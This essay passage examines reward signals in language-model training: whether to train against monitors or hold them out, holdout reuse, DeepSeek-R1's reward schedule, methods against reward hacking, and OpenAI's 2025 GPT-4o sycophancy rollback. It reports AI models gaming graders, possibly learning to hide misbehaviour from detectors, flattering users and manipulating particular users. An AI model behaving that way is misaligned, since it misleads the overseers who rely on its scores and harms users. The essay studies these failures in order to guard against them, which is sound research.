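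Nanda replies that all training applies pressure to some proxy. By convention, developers may train on a model's outputs but shouldn't train on its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, and hardly anyone trains on its internals. He sees no fundamental reason why training on outputs should be acceptable and training on internals forbidden, and thinks researchers should settle the question by experiment. Internals might also show things that are hard to specify from behaviour, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew it was being watched.

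Bronson Schoen, another safety researcher, answered that developers need a held-out detector. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought and the model's internals. If the developer trains on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may now be hiding it there too, and the developer has nothing left to check. Schoen also expects laboratories to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide things, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

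Nanda responded that "held out detector" covers many different things. If training breaks a simple linear probe, a more complex probe or a probe for a different concept may still work. He also doubts that developers would lose much today, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector and regards the use of interpretability in published safety evaluations as experimental. He therefore thinks the case against training on a tool requires evidence that the tool was useful, as well as evidence that training breaks it.

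Much of this disagreement is about whether a model that learns to fool one detector will also fool the others. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats this as the main consideration in deciding which signals to train on and which to keep for checking. A signal that was never in the reward can still be a poor check if it is wrong in the same cases as a signal that was.

MacDermott's numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose the developer trains on the first test, so that all 1,000 models pass it and 100 of them are aligned, and holds back a second test with the same accuracy. If the second test's mistakes are independent of the first's, 90 aligned models and 90 misaligned ones pass it, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the tricks that fool the first test also fool the second one half the time, 450 misaligned models pass. The held-back test is then of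 little use, because passing it raises a model's chance of being aligned only from 10% to 17%.

A signal kept for checking needs more than a different name or rubric from the one used in training. Two graders built from the same language model may well share blind spots, and a probe trained afresh after the run may or may not detect what an earlier probe missed. A reader of the essay suggested measuring the overlap in what signals miss by training a model against one of several detection methods, then recording how much the misbehaviour falls and how much worse the other methods become at catching what remains. A developer could do this on small models before deciding which signals to hold back, though the results might not carry over to large ones.

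Training needs a score for every rollout, while checking needs scores for only a sample of them, so a developer can train on the signal that takes fewer resources to run and keep the other for checking. Yang and colleagues divided their two graders this way, although both were language models and may have shared some weaknesses.

The essay leans towards training on some proxies, perhaps many, and keeping others for evaluation. In places it goes further, suggesting that developers could plausibly train on all their detectors if these were diverse enough, because behaving well might then be easier to learn than fooling every one of them. Some experiments with detectors in the reward, covered in a later section, partly support this idea. Critics in the comments replied that developers would need a held-out test to find out whether the gamble had worked.

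The critics have the stronger argument here. Instead of using a held-out test, the essay proposes thinking through the training set-up and judging which outcome is more likely, but its author admits that intuitions about training runs are often poor. The author does identify a real drawback to holding a signal back, which is that a model may not reason well in high-stakes situations if its training never included anything like that reasoning. One critic wants the held-out test to be unlike anything in training, and the more closely a developer follows that advice, the less training can improve what the test measures.

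### Checking is also selection

A signal kept out of the reward still influences the released model if the team uses it to choose between versions. For example, a team that trains eight versions and releases the one that scores best on the held-out signal is doing best-of-n selection on whole models.

The selection pressure is limited. Choosing one of eight independently trained models can make a given kind of model at most eight times as likely to be released as it was to be produced by a single run. If one run in 1,000 produces a model that fools the check, at most about 8 releases in 1,000 will be models that fool it. In nats, the limit is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. In MacDermott's example, discarding models can increase the share of any kind by at most 5.6 times. The misaligned models that pass reach this limit, rising from 9% of all models trained to 50% of those kept.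 The aligned models that pass also rise from 9% to 50%.

These 2.1 nats measure selection among runs, not the KL divergence between a policy and its starting model. Each of the eight models could be hundreds of nats from its starting point, and choosing among them would still add at most 2.1 nats. Training has no comparable limit, because it can turn a rare trick into the model's usual behaviour.

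Eight checkpoints from one run are usually similar, so choosing among them changes less than choosing among eight separate runs. The winner's score will still be inflated. The highest of eight independent scores drawn from a bell curve is, on average, 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and if half of the variance is noise, half of that lead is luck. The developer can get an unbiased score by testing the winner again on fresh prompts.

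Choosing once among eight versions is a mild case of selecting on the held-out score. In practice, a team checks that score, changes the data or the weights of the training signals, retrains, and checks again. Each new model then depends on the earlier models' held-out scores, so the simple limit for one round of selection no longer covers the whole process.

### How repeated use wears out a held-out signal

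Machine learning has long had this problem with the holdout set, the labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to estimate accuracy. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the estimate is valid because the trained model is independent of those examples. Developers break that independence when they reuse the holdout set, for example by reporting only the best of many models, tuning settings on it, or using it to decide when to stop training.

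Their demonstration uses 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so there is nothing to learn. An imaginary analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a small threshold in each, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier can predict coin tosses with better than 50% accuracy. Checking attributes against the holdout was a sensible precaution against chance correlations, but it selected attributes that matched the holdout by chance.

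*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the same problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score after each attempt. If all k submissions are fixed before anyone sees a score, the chance that any score on n examples is off by more than ε is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n), so the margin of error grows very slowly with k. An entrant who uses earlier scores to build later submissions can make the error much larger. In one attack, the entrant submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each example. The vote matches the hidden labels better than chance, even though the entrant has learned nothing about the task.

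The table applies this to 4,000 hidden labels, the number Blum and Hardt used in their simulation. The middle column comes from their formula at 95% confidence, and the last column is a rough calculation of what the attack achieves.

| Submissions | Margin of error if fixed in advance | Score inflation from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | about 4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | about 11 points |
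| 4,000 | 3.9 points | about 21 points |

Accuracy on fresh examples stays at 50% throughout. The error from the attack grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions.

The remedy in both papers is to release less information. Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, gives an entrant a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of one percentage point, an entrant can improve only about 100 times, however many attempts they make. The worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises that bound by about a quarter, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard, which grows with the square root of the number of attempts, rises tenfold.

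Dwork and colleagues describe a similar tool, Thresholdout, which compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout figure with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst can no longer query the holdout. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

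Their second method, SparseValidate, shows why pass/fail checks stay reliable for longer when nearly everything passes. The worst-case chance of being misled grows in proportion to the number of different histories of answers that the analyst could have seen, because each history could have led to a different next step. Twenty pass/fail answers allow about a million histories. If testing stops after the first failure, the record contains at most one failure, and only 21 histories are possible. This is a reason for developers to report "pass" or "fail" to the training team instead of a detailed score, and to use the check on models that the team already expects to pass.

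These are worst-case results, and ordinary use seems to do less harm. Blum and Hardt studied a Kaggle photo-quality competition with 1,785 processed submissions from 200 teams and public scores based on 3,600 examples. They found little overfitting, and chance could account for the differences between public and final scores. Their explanation is that people who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best already behave much as the Ladder would make them. This is reassuring for a team that uses a held-out signal sparingly, but less so for an automated system that runs thousands of experiments and uses every decimal place of the score.

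A check also becomes unreliable sooner when several teams share it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, under the Ladder, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If five teams in a laboratory consult the same held-out set separately, the set should be about five times as large as one team would need.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who suggests applying the same statistical practice to alignment. Developers would give a model more scrutiny the more rounds of adjustment it has been through. They would also keep some tests out of training entirely and abandon the whole process if any of them detected a problem. The second rule works only if the developer really does stop, because if the team adjusts something and tries again, the test has begun to guide the training.

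The theorems also cover only part of what can go wrong with a held-out grader. They concern a finite set of correctly labelled examples, where the danger is that a model fits the quirks of those examples, and fresh examples from the same source solve that problem. But a grader can also have a consistent bias, such as scoring confident answers too highly. Repeatedly selecting models by its scores will favour those that benefit from the bias, and they will score just as well on new prompts. Replacing the prompts therefore doesn't help, and the developer needs human judgements or a signal that doesn't share the grader's bias.

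## When should a new signal start to count, and with how much weight?

A developer who has decided to train on a signal must still choose when to add it to the reward and how much weight to give it relative to the other signals. Laboratories rarely publish these choices, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward schedule of a large training run and explains why the Chinese company DeepSeek added one kind of signal late.

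### DeepSeek's last 400 steps

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with only verifiers and an equally weighted format rule as rewards. The format rule checked that the model put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek kept reward models out of reasoning tasks because it had seen policies game them in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the run.

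R1-Zero was good at maths and code, but it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To build R1, DeepSeek trained a model to imitate a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, and then trained it to imitate about 800,000 more examples. The final stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek added general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the last 400.

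The reward in the final stage was a plain sum:

reward = reasoning + general + language

The reasoning term used the same rules as R1-Zero. The general term was a reward model's score plus a format reward. The language term was the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. Each prompt used only some of these terms, because a maths problem has no preference score and a request for a poem has no verifier.

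Two reward models supplied the preference scores, one for helpfulness prompts and one for safety prompts. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 had judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of winning and losing answers across the dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score answers higher just for being long. During R1's training, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary, which limited its interference with the reasoning. The safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, scored the whole response, including the chain of thought.

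DeepSeek says it kept the preference phase short because more steps might lead to reward hacking. The evidence is one graph in a supplement, in which the reward rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. DeepSeek blames biases in the helpfulness reward model. That may be right, but the reward model doesn't score contest programming, so the answers could have become more helpful while the model being trained lost some coding skill. That would be a trade-off between tasks rather than gaming. Human ratings of the answers would help settle this, but the supplement gives none.

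Either explanation is a reason to limit the phase. But neither the supplement nor the description of the final stage compares 400 steps with other lengths, or a late start with an early one, so the number 400 is one team's judgement about one run. DeepSeek did publish a comparison of training with and without the language reward, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but the mixing stayed stable with it. The reward left maths results about the same and made coding slightly worse.

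The final stage changed the model's benchmark results as follows:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General requests, with a language model as judge | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | Difficult general requests, with a language model as judge | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions about format | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 78.1 | 79.8 |
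| Codeforces rating | Contest programming | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| C-SimpleQA | Factual questions in Chinese | 66.9 | 63.7 |

These figures cover all 1,700 steps, so they don't isolate the effect of the preference rewards. Still, the last 400 steps probably account for most of the improvement on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. The earlier stage of reinforcement learning, which used no preference rewards, had raised AlpacaEval only from 50.1 to 55.8 and lowered ArenaHard from 77.0 to 73.2.

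The ArenaHard result is also weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek had V3 judge the helpfulness pairs with ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the reward model used to train R1 had learned from the benchmark's criteria. The benchmark isn't an independent check, even though its judge was a different model, GPT-4 Turbo. Votes by Chatbot Arena users are better evidence. In January 2025, R1 shared first place there in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, so people evidently liked the finished model. But DeepSeek reports no such votes for Dev3, so we can't tell from the Arena ranking how much the preference phase contributed.

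### Starting with mathematics and code

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance tested the order of training more directly in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They used three kinds of signal. Verifiers ran code or checked answers. On other tasks with a known solution, a grader compared the model's answer with that solution. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the grader compared the answer with the best of several that an earlier version of the model had written.

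Test scores on tasks with verifiers rose throughout training. When the grader had a known solution, scores rose until about step 2,800. Without one, they rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. Shen and colleagues therefore started with coding prompts alone, gradually added maths, and ended with the full mixture. They wanted performance on the open-ended tasks to peak before the policy learned to exploit the grader.

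On the larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, the new order raised the overall score on the harder test set only slightly, from 35.1 to 35.4. Coding and science scores each rose by a little over a point, but scores on unfamiliar kinds of task fell by 0.8.

Changing the choice of prompts helped more, raising the overall score from 34.0 to 35.1. The team had collected five million new prompts, and on about 90% of them the grader rated the model's answer above the reference answer. The researchers read these answers and found that many were gaming the grader and were worse than the references. Gaming was more severe at higher scores. They kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, and performance fell when they kept 20% or 50% instead. Low-scoring prompts are also harder, which may explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that leaving a signal out on prompts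 where the current policy already games it is a useful precaution.

Human raters also preferred the model trained with both changes, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4 for the baseline. There is no human result for the order alone.

Shen and colleagues offer another reason to put maths and code first. Open-ended tasks mostly teach a model to recognise large differences between answers. Learning these early may make it harder to learn subtle ones later, though Shen and colleagues did not test this hypothesis separately. They measured the difference between answers by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. When the grader had no known solution, it gave nearly the same score to answers that differed only slightly, whereas the verifiers gave them clearly different scores.

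Neither DeepSeek nor ByteDance separated the effect of introducing a signal late from the effect of using it for fewer steps. A signal introduced at step 1,300 of 1,700 is both late and limited to 400 steps. A developer could separate the two effects by using the signal for the first 400 steps of one run and the last 400 of another, then comparing the finished models. Until somebody does this, the evidence for using an exploitable signal for fewer steps is stronger than the evidence for using it at the end.

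### What a weight does

A developer can also introduce a signal early but give it a low weight. How much protection this offers depends on the strength of the KL penalty. The policy that best balances the reward against that penalty has an exact mathematical form, which *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses to combine several signals. For one signal, it is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(weight × score ÷ β)

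where β is the strength of the penalty and ∝ means "proportional to". If one output scores higher than another, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(weight × gap ÷ β). The weight is inside the exponential, so doubling it squares the factor.

Suppose 0.1% of the starting model's outputs use some exploit, the signal scores these 1 point above all the others, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the exploit becomes this common:

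| Weight | Odds multiplied by | Share of outputs using the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.75 | 1,808 | 64% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 96% |

A team that tried the signal at quarter weight and read 100 outputs would have a 30% chance of seeing no example of the exploit. If they saw one or two, they might take it for a minor flaw. At full weight, nearly every output would contain the exploit, so finding no problem at low weight does not guarantee that there will be none at full weight.

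The trial is more useful if the team already knows which exploit to count. In 10,000 outputs, the team would find about 10 examples with the signal off and 120 at quarter weight, a twelvefold increase. Going from zero to full weight takes four such steps, each multiplying the odds by twelve, for a total of roughly 20,000. The team could therefore predict the disaster at full weight from the trial. This works only for exploits that somebody has identified, and only if the trial ran long enough for the model to get near the optimum for quarter weight.

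A lower weight also reduces the signal's benefits. Suppose another 20% of the starting outputs are really better, and the signal scores them 0.3 above ordinary ones. At half weight, these better answers grow to 49% of outputs and the exploit to 8%. At full weight, the exploit grows to 82% and the better answers fall from 20% to 15%. Raising the weight can therefore produce the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured as training continued.

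Raising the weight gradually gives the team more chances to stop, if someone checks the outputs after each increase, but it doesn't change the optimum, which depends only on the final weight. Real training may end well short of that optimum, and a very rare exploit may never appear in a rollout. The percentages in the example are therefore limits that training approaches, and a short run could look much better.

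### When a low weight has little effect

Lowering a signal's weight may change nothing under GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If only one signal separates the rollouts for a prompt, quartering its weight quarters both the differences and the standard deviation, so the result stays the same. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that this makes any linear rescaling of the reward ineffective.

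For example, suppose DeepSeek's language reward scores 16 correct attempts at a maths problem, where half keep 99% of their reasoning in the right language and half keep 100%. GRPO scales this difference of 0.01 up to advantages of −1 and +1, as large as if half of the answers had been wrong. Cutting the language reward's weight to a tenth would not change these advantages. The weight would matter only on problems where another reward also varied between attempts.

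Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so lowering a signal's weight does reduce its effect on training. A developer who plans to phase in a signal by weight should check which version the training code uses.

The KL penalty can also be weaker than it appears. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, and it kept most of that stage's settings in the final one. The effects of successive periods multiply, so four periods with a signal at quarter weight, each reaching its optimum, lead to the same policy as one period at full weight. DeepSeek's penalty coefficient was also only 0.001. If we take the formula at face value and ignore GRPO's rescaling,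 a score gap of 0.01 would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by 22,000. A penalty that small does little to restrain a flawed signal, and the limit of 400 steps probably provided most of the restraint.

A signal's weight and the length of the training run have to be chosen together. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) notes that the best weights for a combined reward depend on how long the run will last. Early stopping is also hard to time with several signals, because each becomes misleading at a different point. Some methods therefore limit each signal's influence separately.

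### Giving less credit for very high scores

Fu and colleagues use a reward that levels off as the reward model's score rises. They subtract the score of a reference answer from the score of the policy's answer to the same prompt, then convert the difference into the Bradley–Terry probability that the policy's answer beats the reference. With this method, called Preference As Reward (PAR), a 3-point lead gives a reward of 0.95, and doubling the lead to 6 adds less than 0.05.

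Suppose an honest answer scores 2 points above the reference and an exploit scores 6 points above it. The exploit's lead over the honest answer is 4 points in raw scores but only 0.12 under PAR. With β at 0.1, optimal training on the PAR scores would multiply the odds of the exploit against the honest answer by about 3, while training on the raw scores would multiply them by e^40, which is more than 10^17. PAR would still multiply the odds of the honest answer against one that tied with the reference by about 45. The exploit still scores highest, so PAR weakens the incentive to exploit but doesn't remove it.

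In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 judge its answers against those of the starting model. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, adjusted for answer length. The starting model scores 50% by definition.

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified reward | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| Clipping around the running average | 70.6% | 0.0% |
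| Rescaling to the range seen so far | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| PAR | 69.4% | 70.8% |

At their peaks, PAR and the unmodified reward produced equally good models, but PAR made the stopping time much less important. A model trained to the end with the unmodified reward lost nearly every comparison. When training continued for a second pass, rescaling also failed, while PAR's win rate held up. Fu and colleagues still expect reward hacking to appear if training goes on long enough.

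The failure of clipping suggests that a ceiling on scores has to stay fixed. Clipping limited scores to within one standard deviation of their running average, and that limit can rise along with the scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced hacking.

The results may not carry over to GRPO. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking in their GRPO runs even without PAR, and adding PAR improved the later stages only slightly. They suspect that much of the trouble with PPO comes from its critic, a second network trained to predict future reward, which very large scores can destabilise. If so, part of PAR's benefit comes from stabilising PPO, and that part wouldn't help a developer whose policy is exploiting a flaw under another algorithm.

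### Turning the weight down at a threshold

Moskovitz and colleagues adjust each signal's weight during training, based on what they call its proxy point, the score at which the signal stops being a good guide to quality. The training code raises the weight while the policy's average score is below that point and lowers it once the score passes it. In their versions with a minimum score, the weight can drop to zero, and training then stops rewarding further increases in the score.

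A signal with zero weight can keep rising if it correlates with another signal that still has weight. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also tried versions that hold each score at its target, so training lowers any score that goes too high. In both cases, the main objective can simply be to stay close to the starting model while reaching the required scores.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how well its wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. Training on either reward alone raised the quality score at first and then lowered it. With both rewards together, the best stopping points were different because the two signals were correlated. Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping the scores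 within these new limits improved the results. A developer therefore can't find a threshold for each signal separately and assume it will hold when the signals are combined.

The main difficulty is finding the thresholds. One version of the method needs several complete training runs, with repeated measurements of true quality in each. Another finds the thresholds during a single run but still requires periodic quality measurements. In these experiments, "true quality" was an average of other automatic text measures. For a real assistant, the developer would need human ratings or a trusted grader, and could also use those measurements to decide when to stop an ordinary run. Unlike stopping the run, thresholds allow one signal to stop counting while the others continue.

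The weights also have to change quickly enough. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a learned reward model and found that the original formula kept a weight high for too long after the score reached its target. Replacing that formula with a simple cap on the weight made it respond faster.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* uses similar mathematics to set a minimum for one signal while maximising another. In a test on pairs of existing answers, the method maximised a safety score while requiring a minimum average helpfulness. The selected answers met the helpfulness requirement on test data and scored higher on safety than before. But the same learned reward models selected and scored the answers, so the test can't show whether a policy would game them.

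### Using several reward models

The last group of methods reduces a signal's influence on outputs whose scores look unreliable. For example, an ensemble of reward models can score the same output, and training can use the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

Suppose three reward models score an honest answer at 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, and an exploit at 4.0, 1.0 and 3.7. The exploit has the higher average, 2.9 against 2.0, but the honest answer has the higher minimum, 1.9 against 1.0. Taking the minimum protects the policy from learning the exploit as long as at least one reward model gives the exploit a low score.

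In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2024) found that such cautious scoring always reduced overoptimisation in their PPO experiments and gave better results than a single reward model. Adding a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation altogether, with no loss of performance. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model in place of human judgement.

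An ensemble of reward models fails when its members make the same mistake. Ono and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) in which policies still exploited misleading features that every reward model had learned to score highly. Shared mistakes are likely when developers train all the reward models on the same data. Running several reward models also takes more computing power.

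A method that needs less compute averages the weights of several reward models into one. Fu and colleagues tested this with five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds and learning rates. The policy won 61% of comparisons after one pass through the data, but its win rate fell during a second pass, so averaging had delayed the decline without preventing it.

Ono and colleagues instead look for unreliable scores with a single reward model. For each rollout, they calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the score from above average to below average, or the reverse. Training gives less weight to rollouts whose scores would flip after a small change, and can reverse the update for the most fragile ones. In tests on summarisation and general instructions, judged by a stronger reward model, this method usually beat the alternatives,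 including an ensemble.

This method needs no extra reward models, but it has a weakness similar to that of ensembles. It detects scores that are close to crossing the group average, but a reward model can also be wrong about scores far from that average. If the reward model has firmly learned that longer answers are better, a padded answer can score far above the average, and the method will treat that score as reliable.

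## Why did a user-feedback signal pass OpenAI's trials and still fail?

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update passed the company's pre-release reviews, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have, including when they were angry or planning something impulsive.

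Most of the public record comes from two accounts. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### The update and the rollback

For each major update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated that model for release. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, among other things.

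It isn't clear how new the thumbs signal was. OpenAI's report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, calls it an additional reward signal. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time after collecting them for years. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Perhaps the ratings had influenced training before and only the separate reward was new. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight that reward had.

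The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored had the same fault to a lesser degree. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complaining about "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version dated from late March and was one of those he meant. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Developers who plan to rely on a rollback should therefore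 keep a version they have tested for the relevant fault, since the previous release may have passed the same inadequate checks.

### What each review could detect

OpenAI reviewed the model in four ways: offline evaluations, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by staff and a small A/B test.

The offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. This gap is hard to excuse, because OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

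The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model. A sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI was also extending its tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress.

The A/B test failed because randomly assigning users to the old or new model can show that the model caused a difference, but not that the difference is good. OpenAI compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. The new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-up, so the ratings were no longer a held-out signal. They would probably have risen whether the model had become more useful or just more flattering, and testing more users would only have measured their approval more precisely.

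OpenAI trained for user approval and also used it to help choose which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company used intelligence and safety scores to narrow many candidates to a handful, then tested those with users. The version called HH internally stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

Later research supports the idea that user approval is a poor test for sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Given a choice of the three, 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

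*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when the distortion had affected the user's value judgements or actions. Users may notice a bad outcome more readily than a false belief. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest reply.

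Testers had liked the model, but many people complained about it after release. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical, so the A/B test could have been right about the average user. OpenAI gave another explanation in its first statement, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone might enjoy being called brilliant once but find it grating by the tenth time.

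An average can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models could learn to manipulate particular users in ways that standard evaluations might not detect. Even an A/B test that counted harmful replies would struggle to detect an increase in rare ones. Suppose each model answers a million prompts. If the old model gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 prompts, it would give about 10 in total. A new model with twice that rate would give about 20, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15.

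### The testers who thought it felt off

Expert staff also spent time talking to the model before release, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although some testers worried about changes in tone and style and some thought the model felt slightly off. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the employees' account suggests a more specific warning than OpenAI's does.

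OpenAI released the model anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was allowing automated evaluations and A/B tests to overrule the testers. That seems right here, because the testers were the only reviewers who could notice a fault that no metric covered, and their judgement didn't depend on user approval. It's less clear how much weight testers' warnings deserve in general. Almost any change of tone may well bother some tester, and OpenAI hasn't said how often these warnings are correct.

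### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

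OpenAI hasn't published the scores behind this assessment, but an invented example shows how such a failure could happen. Suppose the original reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4.

| Changes included | Lead of the honest answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Any one | 0.6 |
| Any two | 0.2 |
| All three | −0.2 |

Training favours honesty with any one or two of the changes but flattery with all three, so a team could test every change and every pair without seeing the fault. A team that had measured the size of honesty's lead, not just whether it was positive, could have added up the three reductions and predicted the problem. That prediction would fail if the changes strengthened or weakened each other's effects, as they may in a real run.

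A new signal can also weaken an old one whose weight stays the same. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, and adding an independent signal with the same variance as the primary one multiplies that standard deviation by about 1.4. The primary signal's contribution to each update then falls to about 71% of what it was. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used, so this is only one possible mechanism.

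Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, after the rollback, teams examined the ingredients of HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This simpler diagnosis may not conflict with OpenAI's report. In the example above, removing any one of the three changes restores the honest answer's lead, so whichever change the team removed first would appear to be the cause.

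Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten changes have 1,024 combinations. A team could instead build the combined model and ten more, each with one change left out, to identify changes that are harmful when combined with the others. This only works if the team measures the relevant behavior, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch. It also promised to improve its offline evaluations, its A/B tests and its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, and to announce updates in more detail,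 including their known limitations.

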